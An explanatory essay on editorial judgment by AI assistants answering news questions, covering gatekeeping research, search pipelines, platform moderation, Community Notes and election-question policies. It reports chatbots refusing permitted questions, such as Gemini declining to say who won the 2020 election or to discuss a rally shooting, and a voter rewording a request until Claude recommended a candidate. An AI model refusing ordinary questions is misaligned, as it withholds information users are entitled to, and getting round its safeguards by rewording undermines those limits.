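# How much editorial judgment an AI assistant should exercise when answering about the news

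## The question and three answers to it

AI assistants are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. All four can search the web before they answer, and people now ask them about current events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about one US adult in ten consulted chatbots for news at least sometimes.

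Any answer about the news requires editorial judgment, which means deciding what to report, which sources to use, how much certainty to express and how to word it. Editors used to make these choices, and even routine questions require them. If a user asks how a parliament voted yesterday, the answer will give the result, but it may leave out the margin or the opposition's complaint that the speaker cut the debate short. A reader who never sees the complaint won't know that the answer omitted it. People disagree about how much of this judgment an assistant should exercise on its own, and journalism researchers were debating the same question about human journalists decades before AI assistants existed.

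### Mr. Gates

A person who decides what becomes news is usually called a "gatekeeper", a term that comes from a study of food. In 1942 a field staff under the social psychologist Kurt Lewin interviewed 107 housewives in a Midwestern town to find out why people eat what they eat. In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change*, Lewin reasoned that families eat most of the food that reaches the table, so explaining what people eat means explaining how food gets there. It travels through channels such as the shop, the garden and home canning, and a gatekeeper decides what enters each channel. In the families studied, the gatekeeper was nearly always the wife. Lewin later extended the idea to news items.

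David Manning White, a journalism researcher who had known Lewin in Iowa, looked for a gatekeeper in a newsroom. His study, *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1964; first published in 1950), followed one wire editor, who chose among the dispatches that news agencies sent to his paper. Mr. Gates, as White called him, was in his mid-forties, had about 25 years in journalism, and worked for a morning paper with a circulation of roughly 30,000. *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) identifies the paper as the *Peoria Star*. From 6 to 13 February 1949, Mr. Gates kept every dispatch he rejected. At one in the morning, after his pages were made up, he went through the rejected dispatches and wrote on each one why he had turned it down, if he could remember.

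Mr. Gates received about 12,400 column inches of copy from three agencies that week and printed 1,297, around a tenth. White sorted his reasons for rejecting the rest. In 423 cases Mr. Gates had thought the event not worth reporting ("trivial", "slop", "he's too Red"). In another 910 he had passed over one report among several, or found the item too remote. Of those 910 notes, 640 were about space, and in 172 he wrote that he was waiting for a later story or for more information. A dispatch with a good chance of the front page at half past seven might be of no use at eleven, when the pages were nearly full.

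White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective". His counts only partly support this, since nearly half of all the notes concern space, which was limited by the size of the paper. But the notes are not always reliable evidence of motive. That week a cardinal complained that the news agencies were not giving their sources in reports on a trial in Hungary, and all three agencies sent out the complaint. Mr. Gates rejected it each time. On the first copy he wrote that it was itself propaganda, and on the second, "No space-pure propaganda". Asked about his prejudices, he listed President Truman's economics, daylight saving time and warm beer, and admitted to not helping "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome", apparently meaning the Catholic Church.

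Later researchers thought that White had looked at the wrong gate. Reese and Ballinger point out that an editor choosing between similar agency stories has little power, because the agencies have already decided what he can choose from. Whitney (1982) cites a study of 24 Iowa dailies that took all their non-local news from one Associated Press circuit. The study ranked subjects by their share of the copy the agency supplied and by their share of what the papers printed, and the two rankings had a correlation of .915, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mr. Gates departed from his supply a little more (science was 1.7% of what he received and 4.9% of what he used), but human interest stories were the largest category in both. Gieber (1956) described the ideal wire editor as someone who selects for readers' needs with skill and judgment. The sixteen Wisconsin editors he studied struck him as "passive",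 in White's summary, and made no truly critical examination of the wire copy.

Reese and Ballinger's second criticism is that the gate metaphor, in which items are either in or out, omits framing, or how a story presents its facts. This criticism matters more for assistants than it did for Mr. Gates. He wrote headlines and trimmed copy, but most of the sentences in his paper came from the agencies, whereas an assistant writes every sentence itself.

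### From question to answer

The language model inside an assistant learns from a large body of text that ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff, which is always some way in the past. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff in June 2026. Anthropic lists the same cutoff for the newer Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026. The training text for these models includes nothing about this morning's events, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that a model asked about recent events may not have accurate information.

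In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues tested six models on five-option multiple-choice questions drawn from same-day BBC reporting. They ran the US and Canadian questions twice, once with web search and once without. Without search, accuracy fell by 31 percentage points for GPT-5, the least affected model, and by 46 for Grok 4, the most affected. The models still chose the right answer 51 to 61% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing. Part of that accuracy comes from background knowledge, because much news continues an older story. A model can therefore produce a plausible account of today's news from what it learned about last year, and the user may not notice.

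So the assistant has to search. The companies' documentation, as it stood between August and November 2026, describes much the same sequence of steps for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and each step involves a choice.

1. The model decides whether to search at all. Anthropic's *Web search tool* page names recent events, current prices and facts about people that may have changed as reasons to search, and established facts as a reason to answer directly. Developers who build on the model can move that threshold through the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. The choice here is whether a question counts as settled.

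2. It writes the search queries. In an example from OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a researcher's question about cancer drugs becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", and a narrower query follows once the first results are in. ChatGPT may also work in the user's rough location and saved memories. The words decide a good deal: "port attack" and "port explosion cause" will not bring back the same pages.

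3. A search engine returns pages in ranked order. OpenAI says only that ChatGPT ranks by "multiple factors" meant to favour relevant and reliable information, and a site has to admit OpenAI's crawler to be eligible. Developers can narrow the field further. OpenAI lets them allow or block up to 100 web domains, and its sample code for a medical question blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

4. The model selects passages. It may open a page and search within it. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write a short program that filters the results before it reads them, which saves processing. Whatever the filter treats as irrelevant cannot influence the answer.

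5. It composes the answer. Google gives this step one sentence in its documentation, though most of what an editor would recognise as editing happens here: which account comes first, whether a minister "said" or "claimed", whether a conflict between two reports survives the summary.

6. It attaches citations. In Google's example, an answer about the Euro 2024 football final has two sentences, one with a link to Al Jazeera and the other with a link to UEFA. The links need not cover everything the model read. OpenAI tells developers that the pages a model consulted often outnumber the pages it cites, and warns users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect.

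Steps 2 to 4 can repeat. Anthropic estimates one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison.

The model is therefore in roughly the same position as Mr. Gates, at the end of a chain of earlier gates, and depends on what the ranking supplies much as he depended on the wire. Suzgun and colleagues traced over 70% of the errors in their test to retrieval, the stage at which an assistant finds and reads documents. Rejected material is harder to study now than in 1949, when Mr. Gates could fill a box with the dispatches he turned down. A developer can ask OpenAI's system for every page the model consulted, but that list omits pages that ranked too low for the model to see.

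### Three positions

The neutral conduit position is that an assistant should pass on what sources say, with attribution, and add no verdict of its own. The main reason is that an assistant lacks the standing to rule on contested facts. It has no reporters on the scene, the company behind it has no mandate to settle such disputes, and a wrong ruling could go out to everyone who asks. In the strong form, the assistant adds nothing at all. The six steps make that hard to achieve, since an assistant that has written its own queries and read a selection of pages has already added something before it starts its answer. The weak form allows the assistant to select sources but not to take sides between them.

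The cautious gatekeeper position is that an assistant should withhold, delay or redirect answers where error or harm is likely, because some mistakes are hard to undo. A false accusation against a named person can spread widely before a correction reaches the same people, while someone who waits until the evening for a better answer usually loses little. Mr. Gates's 172 notes about waiting were decisions of this type. A strong gatekeeper declines whole subjects, such as every question about an attack still in progress, while a weak one gives the settled facts and withholds only the dangerous part.

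The transparent authority position is that an assistant should say what the evidence supports and show its sources, reasons and doubts. Its defenders can also start from the six steps. They can argue that if the sorting happens anyway, readers are better off with a judgment whose reasons they can check than with one hidden in the order of the paragraphs. In the strong form, the assistant gives its best judgment on every question, however thin the evidence. In the weak form, it gives a judgment only where the evidence clearly favours one account, and otherwise reports how far the evidence goes.

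Real products mix the three. Suzgun and colleagues found published system prompts for two of the assistants they tested, Grok and Claude. The Grok prompt, from November 2025, has the model look for sources that represent "all parties/stakeholders", which suits a conduit, and make politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated, which is closer to an authority. The Claude prompt, which they read in April 2026, has the model admit when it is not certain and point the user to web search, which combines an authority's openness about doubt with a gatekeeper's redirection. Suzgun and colleagues do not claim that such wording changes how accurate the answers are, and it is unclear whether it does, because the two products differ in too many other ways.

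### An explosion at a port

The following case is invented. At two in the afternoon an explosion wrecks part of a container port. At three a user asks an assistant who did it, and the search returns four pages:

- a news agency report of the blast, with eleven people injured and no cause yet from the port authority;
- a statement from the defence ministry of a neighbouring country, which denies any involvement;
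- a local outlet's interview with a dock worker, who saw smoke coming from a fertiliser warehouse twenty minutes before the blast;
- a post with two million views that blames a militant group, by name, over a video of a missile strike with no place or date.

The wording of the question is a problem because "who did it" assumes that somebody did, and none of the four pages establishes that.

A conduit would answer along these lines:

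> A news agency reports that an explosion at the port injured eleven people at about 2 p.m. It says the port authority has not given a cause. The neighbouring country's defence ministry denies involvement. A local outlet quotes a dock worker who saw smoke from a fertiliser warehouse beforehand. A widely shared post blames a militant group.

Every sentence is accurate and has a source. The reader still has to work out that the four items differ greatly in worth, and if the assistant repeats the group's name, as a strict conduit would, it passes on an accusation the reader may not have heard. A weak conduit could leave the post out, but it would then be neutral between its sources only because it had already dropped one of them.

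The gatekeeper's answer is shorter:

> This happened about an hour ago, and nobody has confirmed a cause. It is too early to say whether anyone was responsible. The news agency is updating its report, so a later search should find more.

This harms nobody's reputation. But it also withholds the dock worker's account, the only information on the four pages about the cause, and a user who wants a name can still easily find one in the viral post. A strong gatekeeper would refuse to discuss the subject, and so would also fail to correct the user's assumption.

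A transparent authority, in the weak form, would write something like this:

> Nobody has shown that the blast was deliberate. The port authority has not given a cause. One dock worker saw smoke from a fertiliser warehouse about twenty minutes before the blast, which would fit an accidental fire, but this is only one person's account. The neighbouring country denies involvement, as it probably would whether or not it was responsible. A viral post blames a militant group, but its video doesn't show where or when it was filmed, so it is not evidence about this port. Investigators' findings could change this.

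This answer is the most useful of the three if it is right, but it can be wrong in more ways than the others. For example, the smoke might have come from a first, smaller strike. In the strong form, the assistant would also call the explosion a probable accident an hour after it happened, based on one man's account.

All three answers also depend on the assistant having retrieved all four pages. If the local outlet blocks the assistant's crawler, or publishes in a language the search engine covers badly, the conduit's list and the authority's reasoning will both leave out the smoke, and readers of either answer couldn't tell that anything was missing.

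Four hours later, investigators confirm that a fire in the warehouse set off the blast, and the agency traces the missile video to another country three years earlier. The gatekeeper no longer has a reason to wait and can report an accident, as the authority does. A conduit that keeps to its rule still gives the finding and the post one after the other, each with its source, and leaves the reader to choose between them. By evening, the sharpest disagreement has shifted from whether to say anything about the cause to whether an assistant may call the post false.

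## How social media platforms judged news, and what followed

For about a decade, social media companies have had to decide whether to hold a story back and who may call a post false. Between 2016 and 2025, the largest of them tried human curators, software, emergency limits on one newspaper article, a list of banned claims and paid fact-checkers, and later abandoned or cut back each of these measures.

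### Trending Topics

In 2014 Facebook added a box called Trending beside its news feed. Software picked out subjects that many users had suddenly begun to discuss. Contract curators, many of them trained as journalists, decided which of these were real news and wrote a headline and short description for each. On 9 May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo published a former curator's claim that colleagues routinely left out stories of interest to conservative readers. The former curator had kept a log of the omissions, much as Mr. Gates kept his rejected dispatches. Such a log can show that curators left stories out, but not how often they rejected comparable stories from the left.

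Senator John Thune, the Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded an explanation. Facebook investigated itself and replied two weeks later that curators had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually the same rate, though it could not rule out isolated misconduct. It also dropped a list of news outlets that curators had used to judge a story's importance. On 26 August, it dismissed the curators, saying that a more automated product could cover more topics for more people. The remaining staff would only confirm that each topic matched a real event.

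Within three days Trending was promoting a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for backing Hillary Clinton. Facebook apologised and explained that reviewers had accepted the topic because enough articles and posts were about it. Trending had room for only a few topics, so it still needed a way to choose them even after Facebook had moved it towards being a neutral conduit. It now chose them by the volume of articles and posts, and a popular hoax can easily generate enough of both. Facebook closed Trending in June 2018.

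### The New York Post and the laptop

On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published emails from a laptop that it said Joe Biden's son Hunter had left at a Delaware repair shop. The paper had obtained them through Rudy Giuliani, President Trump's lawyer. Four years earlier, Russian military intelligence had stolen and leaked Democratic emails, and the platforms had spent months preparing for a repeat.

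Facebook showed links to the story to fewer people while it waited for outside fact-checkers. No fact-checker rated the story, and Facebook lifted the limit after about a week. Twitter stopped users from posting the link, even in private messages, and locked the *Post*'s account. Twitter cited its rules against hacked material and the exposure of private information. That same day, Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, called it unacceptable to block links without explanation. On 15 October Twitter narrowed its hacked-material rule to cover only material shared by hackers or people working with them, and a day later it allowed the link. The *Post*'s account stayed locked until 30 October because the paper refused Twitter's instruction to delete its original posts.

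Twitter had no evidence of a hack. In March 2022 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* reported that they had authenticated some of the emails, and in August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to Congress that Facebook should not have demoted the story. The companies had acted on a suspicion about where the emails came from, though the emails' authenticity doesn't prove everything the *New York Post* inferred from them about Joe Biden. The restriction may also have drawn more attention to the story. Zignal Labs, a media analytics firm, found that shares of the article nearly doubled after Twitter's block, although nobody can know how far it would have spread without the block.

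Caution was reasonable on the first afternoon, when outsiders could not establish how the emails had reached the paper. Twitter could have attached a notice to the link saying so, which would have been accurate and easy to withdraw, but it acted as if the question had been settled.

### The claim that Covid-19 was man-made

On 8 February 2021 Facebook expanded the list of Covid-19 claims that it removed outright, adding, among others, the claim that the virus was man-made or manufactured. The company described the new entries as debunked and said it had consulted the World Health Organization and other health bodies. On 26 May it stopped removing claims that the virus was man-made, citing continuing investigations into the virus's origin.

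No proof of a man-made virus had appeared in between, but the question was being taken more seriously. On 14 May eighteen scientists had published a letter in *Science* asking for a proper investigation of both a natural origin and a laboratory accident. The day Facebook dropped its rule, President Biden gave US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the virus's origin. The agencies were divided in the public summary they released that August. Most judged, with low confidence, that the virus had not been genetically engineered, and all considered a laboratory accident plausible.

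The banned claim was still probably false on the evidence available in 2021. A similar claim, that a natural virus had escaped from a laboratory, was an open question, and a moderator working quickly could easily confuse the two. Facebook had also ruled a claim false because there was no evidence for it. It could have written "no evidence supports this so far", which would have remained accurate through the summer.

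### Meta stops paying fact-checkers in the United States

From December 2016 Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, paid outside organisations to check claims, which meant that posts could be rated false without Facebook making the judgment itself. The arrangement still exists in many countries. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its content decisions, describes how it works in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. Fact-checkers look for claims that are timely, widely shared and consequential, and rate them. Meta may then show a post rated "false", "altered" or "partly false" to fewer people and refuse it as an advertisement. Opinion and politicians' speech are exempt, and anyone who disagrees with a rating can appeal.

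Zuckerberg ended the programme in the United States on 7 January 2025. In a video quoted by Nieman Lab, he said fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had "destroyed more trust than they've created". Bill Adair, who co-founded the International Fact-Checking Network, replied in OPB's *Meta says it will end fact checking* (2025) that participants had signed a code requiring them to be transparent and nonpartisan. That answers only part of the charge, because fact-checkers who rate every post fairly can still choose more posts from one side, and signing a code doesn't show whether they did. Zuckerberg also complained of censorship, but the fact-checkers only supplied ratings, and Meta decided how many people would see a post afterwards.

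As a replacement, Meta adopted Community Notes, a system developed at X (formerly Twitter) in which users write corrections and other users decide which ones appear. Meta explains on its *Community Notes* page that it made the change because it doesn't think it should be the arbiter of truth.

### How Community Notes decides

X began the programme in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. At first, a majority of raters decided whether a note counted as helpful. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform replaced majority rule on 28 February 2022 with a "bridging" algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. Stefan Wojcik and colleagues introduced the method in *Birdwatch* (2022). X publishes the code and data, and says that notes do not represent its viewpoint and that its staff cannot edit them.

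A contributor starts by writing a short note on a post and submitting it. In Meta's version the note can have up to 500 characters and must link to a source. Other contributors then rate it. On X they choose between helpful, somewhat helpful and not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0, while Meta offers only helpful and not helpful. The algorithm compares each actual rating with a predicted one:

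> predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept measures how generously a person rates notes in general. The rater factor and the note factor place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint, so their product raises the predicted rating when both are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept measures how well the note did after the algorithm has allowed for generosity and viewpoint. X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

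*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) describes the current settings. Every hour, the system searches for the values that best predict the actual ratings, across about three million notes and 1.5 million raters. It penalises large values, intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so it explains ratings by viewpoint where possible. A note appears only if its intercept is at least 0.40, its factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings. More ratings can reverse the decision until the note's status locks, two weeks after its creation.

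In an invented example, two notes have twenty ratings each, sixteen "helpful" and four "not helpful", so a majority rule would display both. The overall mean is 0.2, all the raters are equally generous (an intercept of zero), and they belong to two camps, with factors of 0.5 and −0.5. All sixteen supporters of note A come from one camp, and its four opponents come from the other. Note B has ten raters from each camp, and eight in each found it helpful.

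Without the penalties, an intercept of 0.3 and a factor of 1 reproduce note A's ratings exactly: 0.2 + 0.3 + (0.5 × 1) = 1 for its supporters, and 0.2 + 0.3 − (0.5 × 1) = 0 for its opponents. Viewpoint explains most of note A's success. The two camps agree about note B, so its factor is 0 and its intercept is 0.6. Its predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, which matches the average in both camps. The penalties then pull these values towards zero, giving the results below.

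| Note | Ratings | Who found it helpful | Note intercept | Note factor | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | all 16 in one camp, none of 4 in the other | 0.25 | 0.78 | No |
| B | 20 | 8 of 10 in each camp | 0.41 | 0 | Yes |
| B, at an earlier stage | 10 | 4 of 5 in each camp | 0.32 | 0 | No |

The last row shows a side effect of the penalty on intercepts. The penalty works like nine extra ratings that add nothing to the note's score, so a good note with few ratings has to wait for more. Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes on X that met every core requirement except a sufficient intercept. About a third already had favourable enough ratings and only needed more of them. Among the older notes in this group, 44% received no further counted ratings after the first day.

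The algorithm has no information about politics and infers the camps only from past ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X keeps the scale to one dimension to avoid fitting noise. An expert consulted by the Oversight Board pointed out that if a country's contributors divided most sharply over a football star, the system would look for agreement across that divide. The board worries that where religion, language and caste divide people in different ways, a note could satisfy the majority groups and still mislead readers about a minority.

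Agreement is also only a proxy for truth. The notes that pass can be very good. In a study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of a set of Covid-19 vaccine notes on X accurate. The bigger problem is that accurate notes can fail. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts for which an accurate note had been proposed, and on 74% of those posts X's users never saw the note. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) argues that the agreement rule gives partisans a veto over notes they dislike. In simulations that Laprevotte cites, a coordinated group of 5 to 20% of raters could suppress a note of its choice.

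### How much notes and labels change

Researchers have tested fact-check labels mostly in survey experiments, where people say whether they believe headlines or would share them. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 such experiments with 14,133 participants in the United States. Labels cut belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the participants who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. Labels can therefore be useful even if Zuckerberg's claim about lost trust is correct.

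A label on one post can also affect how people read the posts around it. In an experiment in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed some participants false headlines with no labels, and showed others false headlines of which only some were labelled. The group that saw no labels said they would share 29.8% of the false headlines. The other group said they would share 16.1% of the labelled ones and 36.2% of the unlabelled ones, presumably because some people took a missing label as a sign that somebody had checked the headline. What people share in a real feed may differ from what they say they would share.

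Studies of Community Notes use real behaviour, but researchers have to estimate how far a post would have spread without its note, for example by comparing it with similar posts that never received one. Laprevotte cites three studies that estimated that notes reduced resharing by 45 to 62%. However, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) compared engagement with misleading tweets before and after users gained access to the feature, and found no significant reduction.

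Both findings can be right because notes come late. Laprevotte gives an estimate that notes have historically become visible after roughly 80% of a post's engagement has happened. If a note halves what is left, the post's total engagement falls by about a tenth, which is hard to detect across a whole platform, especially when most misleading posts never get a note.

Estimates of the delay itself range from six hours to two weeks, largely because researchers time different things:

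- The shortest figure comes from the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's study of X's data from September 2025 to March 2026. It found a median of about six hours from the submission of a note to its first verdict. That excludes the time before anybody wrote the note, and also the many notes that never got a verdict.
- The Oversight Board cites an average delay of 26 hours from one study, and 65.7 hours after the original post from another.
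- Fortune (2025) reported a study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, in which the average wait fell from over 100 days in 2022 to 14 days in 2025. A few notes that wait for weeks will pull such an average up.

Professional fact-checkers aren't necessarily faster. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact-check by an institution came four days after a false narrative first appeared, according to research that Laprevotte cites. But Meta's software can immediately apply a fact-checker's existing rating to new copies of the same claim.

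To try to speed up note-writing, X has let AI systems write notes since 2025, with human contributors still rating them. In the R Street Institute's data, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and X displayed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of notes written by humans. By May 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, found that eight AI contributors were writing half of all visible notes. These systems depend on other people's reporting, and the sources they cited most included Reuters, the BBC and the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. A platform that stops paying fact-checkers may therefore also weaken the notes it uses in their place.

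### Meta's first year and a half with notes

Meta formally introduced Community Notes in the United States in April 2025. Later that year, Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reported that Meta said it had published only 6% of the notes written. By September 2026, Mündges reports, the programme had 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 notes, and Meta said over 200 million people in the United States had seen one in July alone. Meta does not penalise a post that gets a note, so the post stays up and spreads as widely as it otherwise would.

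Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million fact-check labels that Meta applied in the European Union in 2025. This comparison overstates the difference, because the European figure counts every copy of a labelled post, while one note can appear on several identical posts if contributors agree that it fits them. Meta says that notes now appear on twice as many posts a day as labels did under its American fact-checking programme.

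However, those notes mostly appear on different posts. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its programme was newer than X's and needed time.

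The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US election under the new system. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks* (Mantzarlis, 2026) examined 6,519 notes from the month before the vote. Mantzarlis sorted them with an AI model, whose classifications matched a manual check of a sample 90% of the time. About a quarter concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta had exempted from fact-checking, but many offered opinion or needless context. Mantzarlis had to gather the notes from a feed behind Meta's website because the company had not released data comparable to X's.

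In March 2026 the Oversight Board advised Meta to keep Community Notes out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict. It also advised leaving countries with repressive human rights records out of the initial expansion until Meta could show that it protects contributors. In June, on its *Community Notes PAO* page, Meta promised to consider the criteria and report back. In September it began tests in sixteen Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. No notes appear publicly during the tests, and fact-checking continues there until Meta is confident that the replacement works. Days later, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), the board urged the company to keep both fact-checking and notes.

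### From a feed to an answer

A platform mostly ranks other people's writing publicly, while an assistant writes its own answer for one reader. Facebook's Trending feature comes closest to an assistant, because its curators also wrote their own sentences about events that others had reported, working from a queue that software had filled. Its lesson applies almost unchanged to assistants. If nobody chooses a criterion for what goes into an answer, search ranking and repetition will determine what the answer includes.

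The Covid rule also has a counterpart in AI assistants, and it may be harder to fix. Facebook could repeal its rule in a day, and a company can change an assistant's system prompt just as quickly, but the model may also have learned an outdated verdict in training. Until a newer model replaces it, the assistant has to prefer the reporting it retrieves to what it learned.

When Twitter made the mistake of blocking the *Post*'s article in 2020, the *Post*, Congress and every rival newsroom knew within hours, and Twitter changed its rule the next day. An assistant that declines to discuss the emails in that article would look less harmful, because it takes nothing down and users can still find the article with a short search. But when an assistant leaves a story out of a private answer, neither the user nor the newspaper is likely to notice. Platforms reversed their worst decisions partly because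 everybody could see them, and assistants face much less of this pressure.

Community Notes is the hardest of these systems to transfer to an AI assistant, because bridging needs many people from different camps to rate the same text, and a private answer has one reader. A company could ask such a group to rate a sample of answers and adjust its model accordingly. That might improve the wording of answers about long-running disputes, but it would come too late for breaking news, such as an explosion that morning. Grok is a partial exception, since it also replies to users publicly on X, where others can dispute what it writes. Indicator has suggested that these replies could make Community Notes redundant.

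The timing problem, at least, is smaller for assistants. A note usually reaches a post after most of the post's audience has seen it, whereas an assistant can state the doubt in its first sentence. But the assistant has to judge early, when the evidence is thinnest, and nobody else reviews its answer. X can say that a note isn't its view, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what users post, but an AI company is in a weaker position to disown what its own model wrote.

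Human raters review the notes that AI accounts write on X before X displays them. Among the notes that received enough ratings for a verdict, raters found about one in nine unhelpful, and X did not display those. An AI assistant's answers reach its user without such a review, and the figure from X gives a rough idea of how much one might filter out.

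## Deciding whether to answer

Not answering is the simplest safeguard against a bad answer, and it needs no reviewers. Companies do this by having an assistant refuse outright, redirect the user to an official source instead of or alongside an answer, or withhold results until some event, such as the close of polls. A search engine can also leave out its AI summary and show only links.

A topic filter checks each question for listed subjects or names and, when it finds one, shows a prepared text instead of the model's answer. In March 2024, TechCrunch found that Gemini responded to questions about a particular party or candidate with a preset message, which said it was "still learning how to answer this question" and suggested Google Search. Such a filter blocks even harmless questions if they mention a listed subject or name.

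Trained behaviour is less predictable. The company rewards the model during training for declining certain requests, and the model then tends to decline similar ones, but a user can sometimes get an answer by rewording the request. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a Los Angeles voter whom Claude at first declined to advise. She then asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic voting options, and Claude recommended voting for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass.

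Product switches work outside the model. Google's search software determines which searches get an AI summary, and Apple once turned off a category of summaries with a software update. Companies can use any of these mechanisms to carry out a government's orders as well as their own policies.

### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Google had good reason to be cautious about election questions in early 2024. That January, a project at the Institute for Advanced Study (2024) had election officials and other experts test five models on questions that voters might ask. For half of the answers, most of the testers rated the answer "inaccurate". In March, Google began restricting election questions in Gemini in the United States and India, citing "an abundance of caution" (Field, *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*).

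The restrictions went well beyond voting. The Decoder reported in 2024 that neither Gemini nor Microsoft's Copilot would say who had won the 2020 presidential election, and Google said that Gemini avoided election results worldwide. After a gunman shot at Donald Trump at a Pennsylvania rally in July 2024, Gemini answered reporters' questions about the shooting with its standard refusal on "elections and political figures", according to Fox Business' *Google AI chatbot refuses to answer questions about Trump assassination attempt*. Fortune (2024) got the same refusal on election day that November and noted that Google was also limiting AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. ChatGPT responded to a question about recent polls by pointing to news sources such as the Associated Press.

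Google kept its limits on Gemini's political answers after the election. AIChief's *Google Maintains Strict Limits on Gemini’s Political Responses* summarises a test from early 2025 in which TechCrunch found that Gemini still often refused election questions and requests to identify political figures, although OpenAI and Anthropic had loosened the limits on their models.

By June 2026 Gemini and AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, were answering election questions in the United States, but the default results page still left out AI text, as Bernard (2026) found in a quick test for *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*. In September Richardson (2026) announced in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google would bring official voting information and live AP results to Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews. Google may have kept stricter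 limits in other countries. The day after the announcement, Jornal Já (2026), a small Brazilian outlet, reported in *Eleições 2026* that Gemini was still blocking questions about candidates and the electoral calendar in Brazil, a month before the country voted.

OpenAI moved from redirecting users to supplying election data in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by 20 October 2026 ChatGPT was giving American users registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, with links to official sources. It also showed live AP vote counts in the United States and Brazil, but only after polls closed. Waiting for polls to close is a form of delay. OpenAI also leaves the hardest judgment, when to declare a winner, to the AP, which does so only when it is sure that the trailing candidates cannot catch up.

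Anthropic let Claude answer election questions and placed a banner beside the answer linking to TurboVote, a Democracy Works service. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test with more than 600 questions about the midterms, in which Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. A second test mixed 300 legitimate election requests with 300 harmful ones to catch both needless refusals and failures to refuse. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 99.8% of cases. Neither test measured whether the answers were accurate.

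A week before the midterms, one of Google's safeguards seems to have misfired. Bickerton (2026) reported in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* that AI Mode named Trump as the winner of the 2016 and 2024 elections but sent people who asked about 2020 to the Federal Election Commission's website. When Katz (2026) asked the Gemini app about 2020 for *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, it named Joe Biden. Journalists who connected to AI Mode through other countries also got a direct answer.

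Google said that AI Mode checks its election answers against news coverage or AP results for recent races and against historical records for older ones. It said there was a "technical gap" with 2020. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn't Google's AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, guesses that the check failed and the system then redirected users instead of answering. By the evening of 28 October, less than a day after the first screenshots, AI Mode was naming Biden again. Google did not say why the answer had depended on the user's country. Molloy points out that nobody outside the company can tell whether this was a glitch or a decision.

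### Summaries that nobody asked for

Users don't request AI Overviews or Apple's notification summaries, so a company can remove them without refusing anyone. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (June 2026) reported that Google disables AI Overviews for certain news searches, particularly on breaking or developing stories. In the UK, a search for the latest on the Iran war returned a row of publishers' articles, while a search for background returned an Overview.

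Outsiders can't easily tell which news searches Google chooses not to answer. A study of more than 17,000 search results in Australia, from April to June 2025, found AI Overviews on nearly half of the political and news searches. The study included searches on long-running issues, so it does not show that Google broke its own rule on breaking news. On some searches, most often about political figures and sensitive subjects, Google displayed only a notice that no Overview was available. The ADM+S Centre's *Google AI search summaries vary across political and news searches, study finds* (2026) notes that users couldn't tell whether Google lacked reliable information, had a technical problem or had chosen not to answer.

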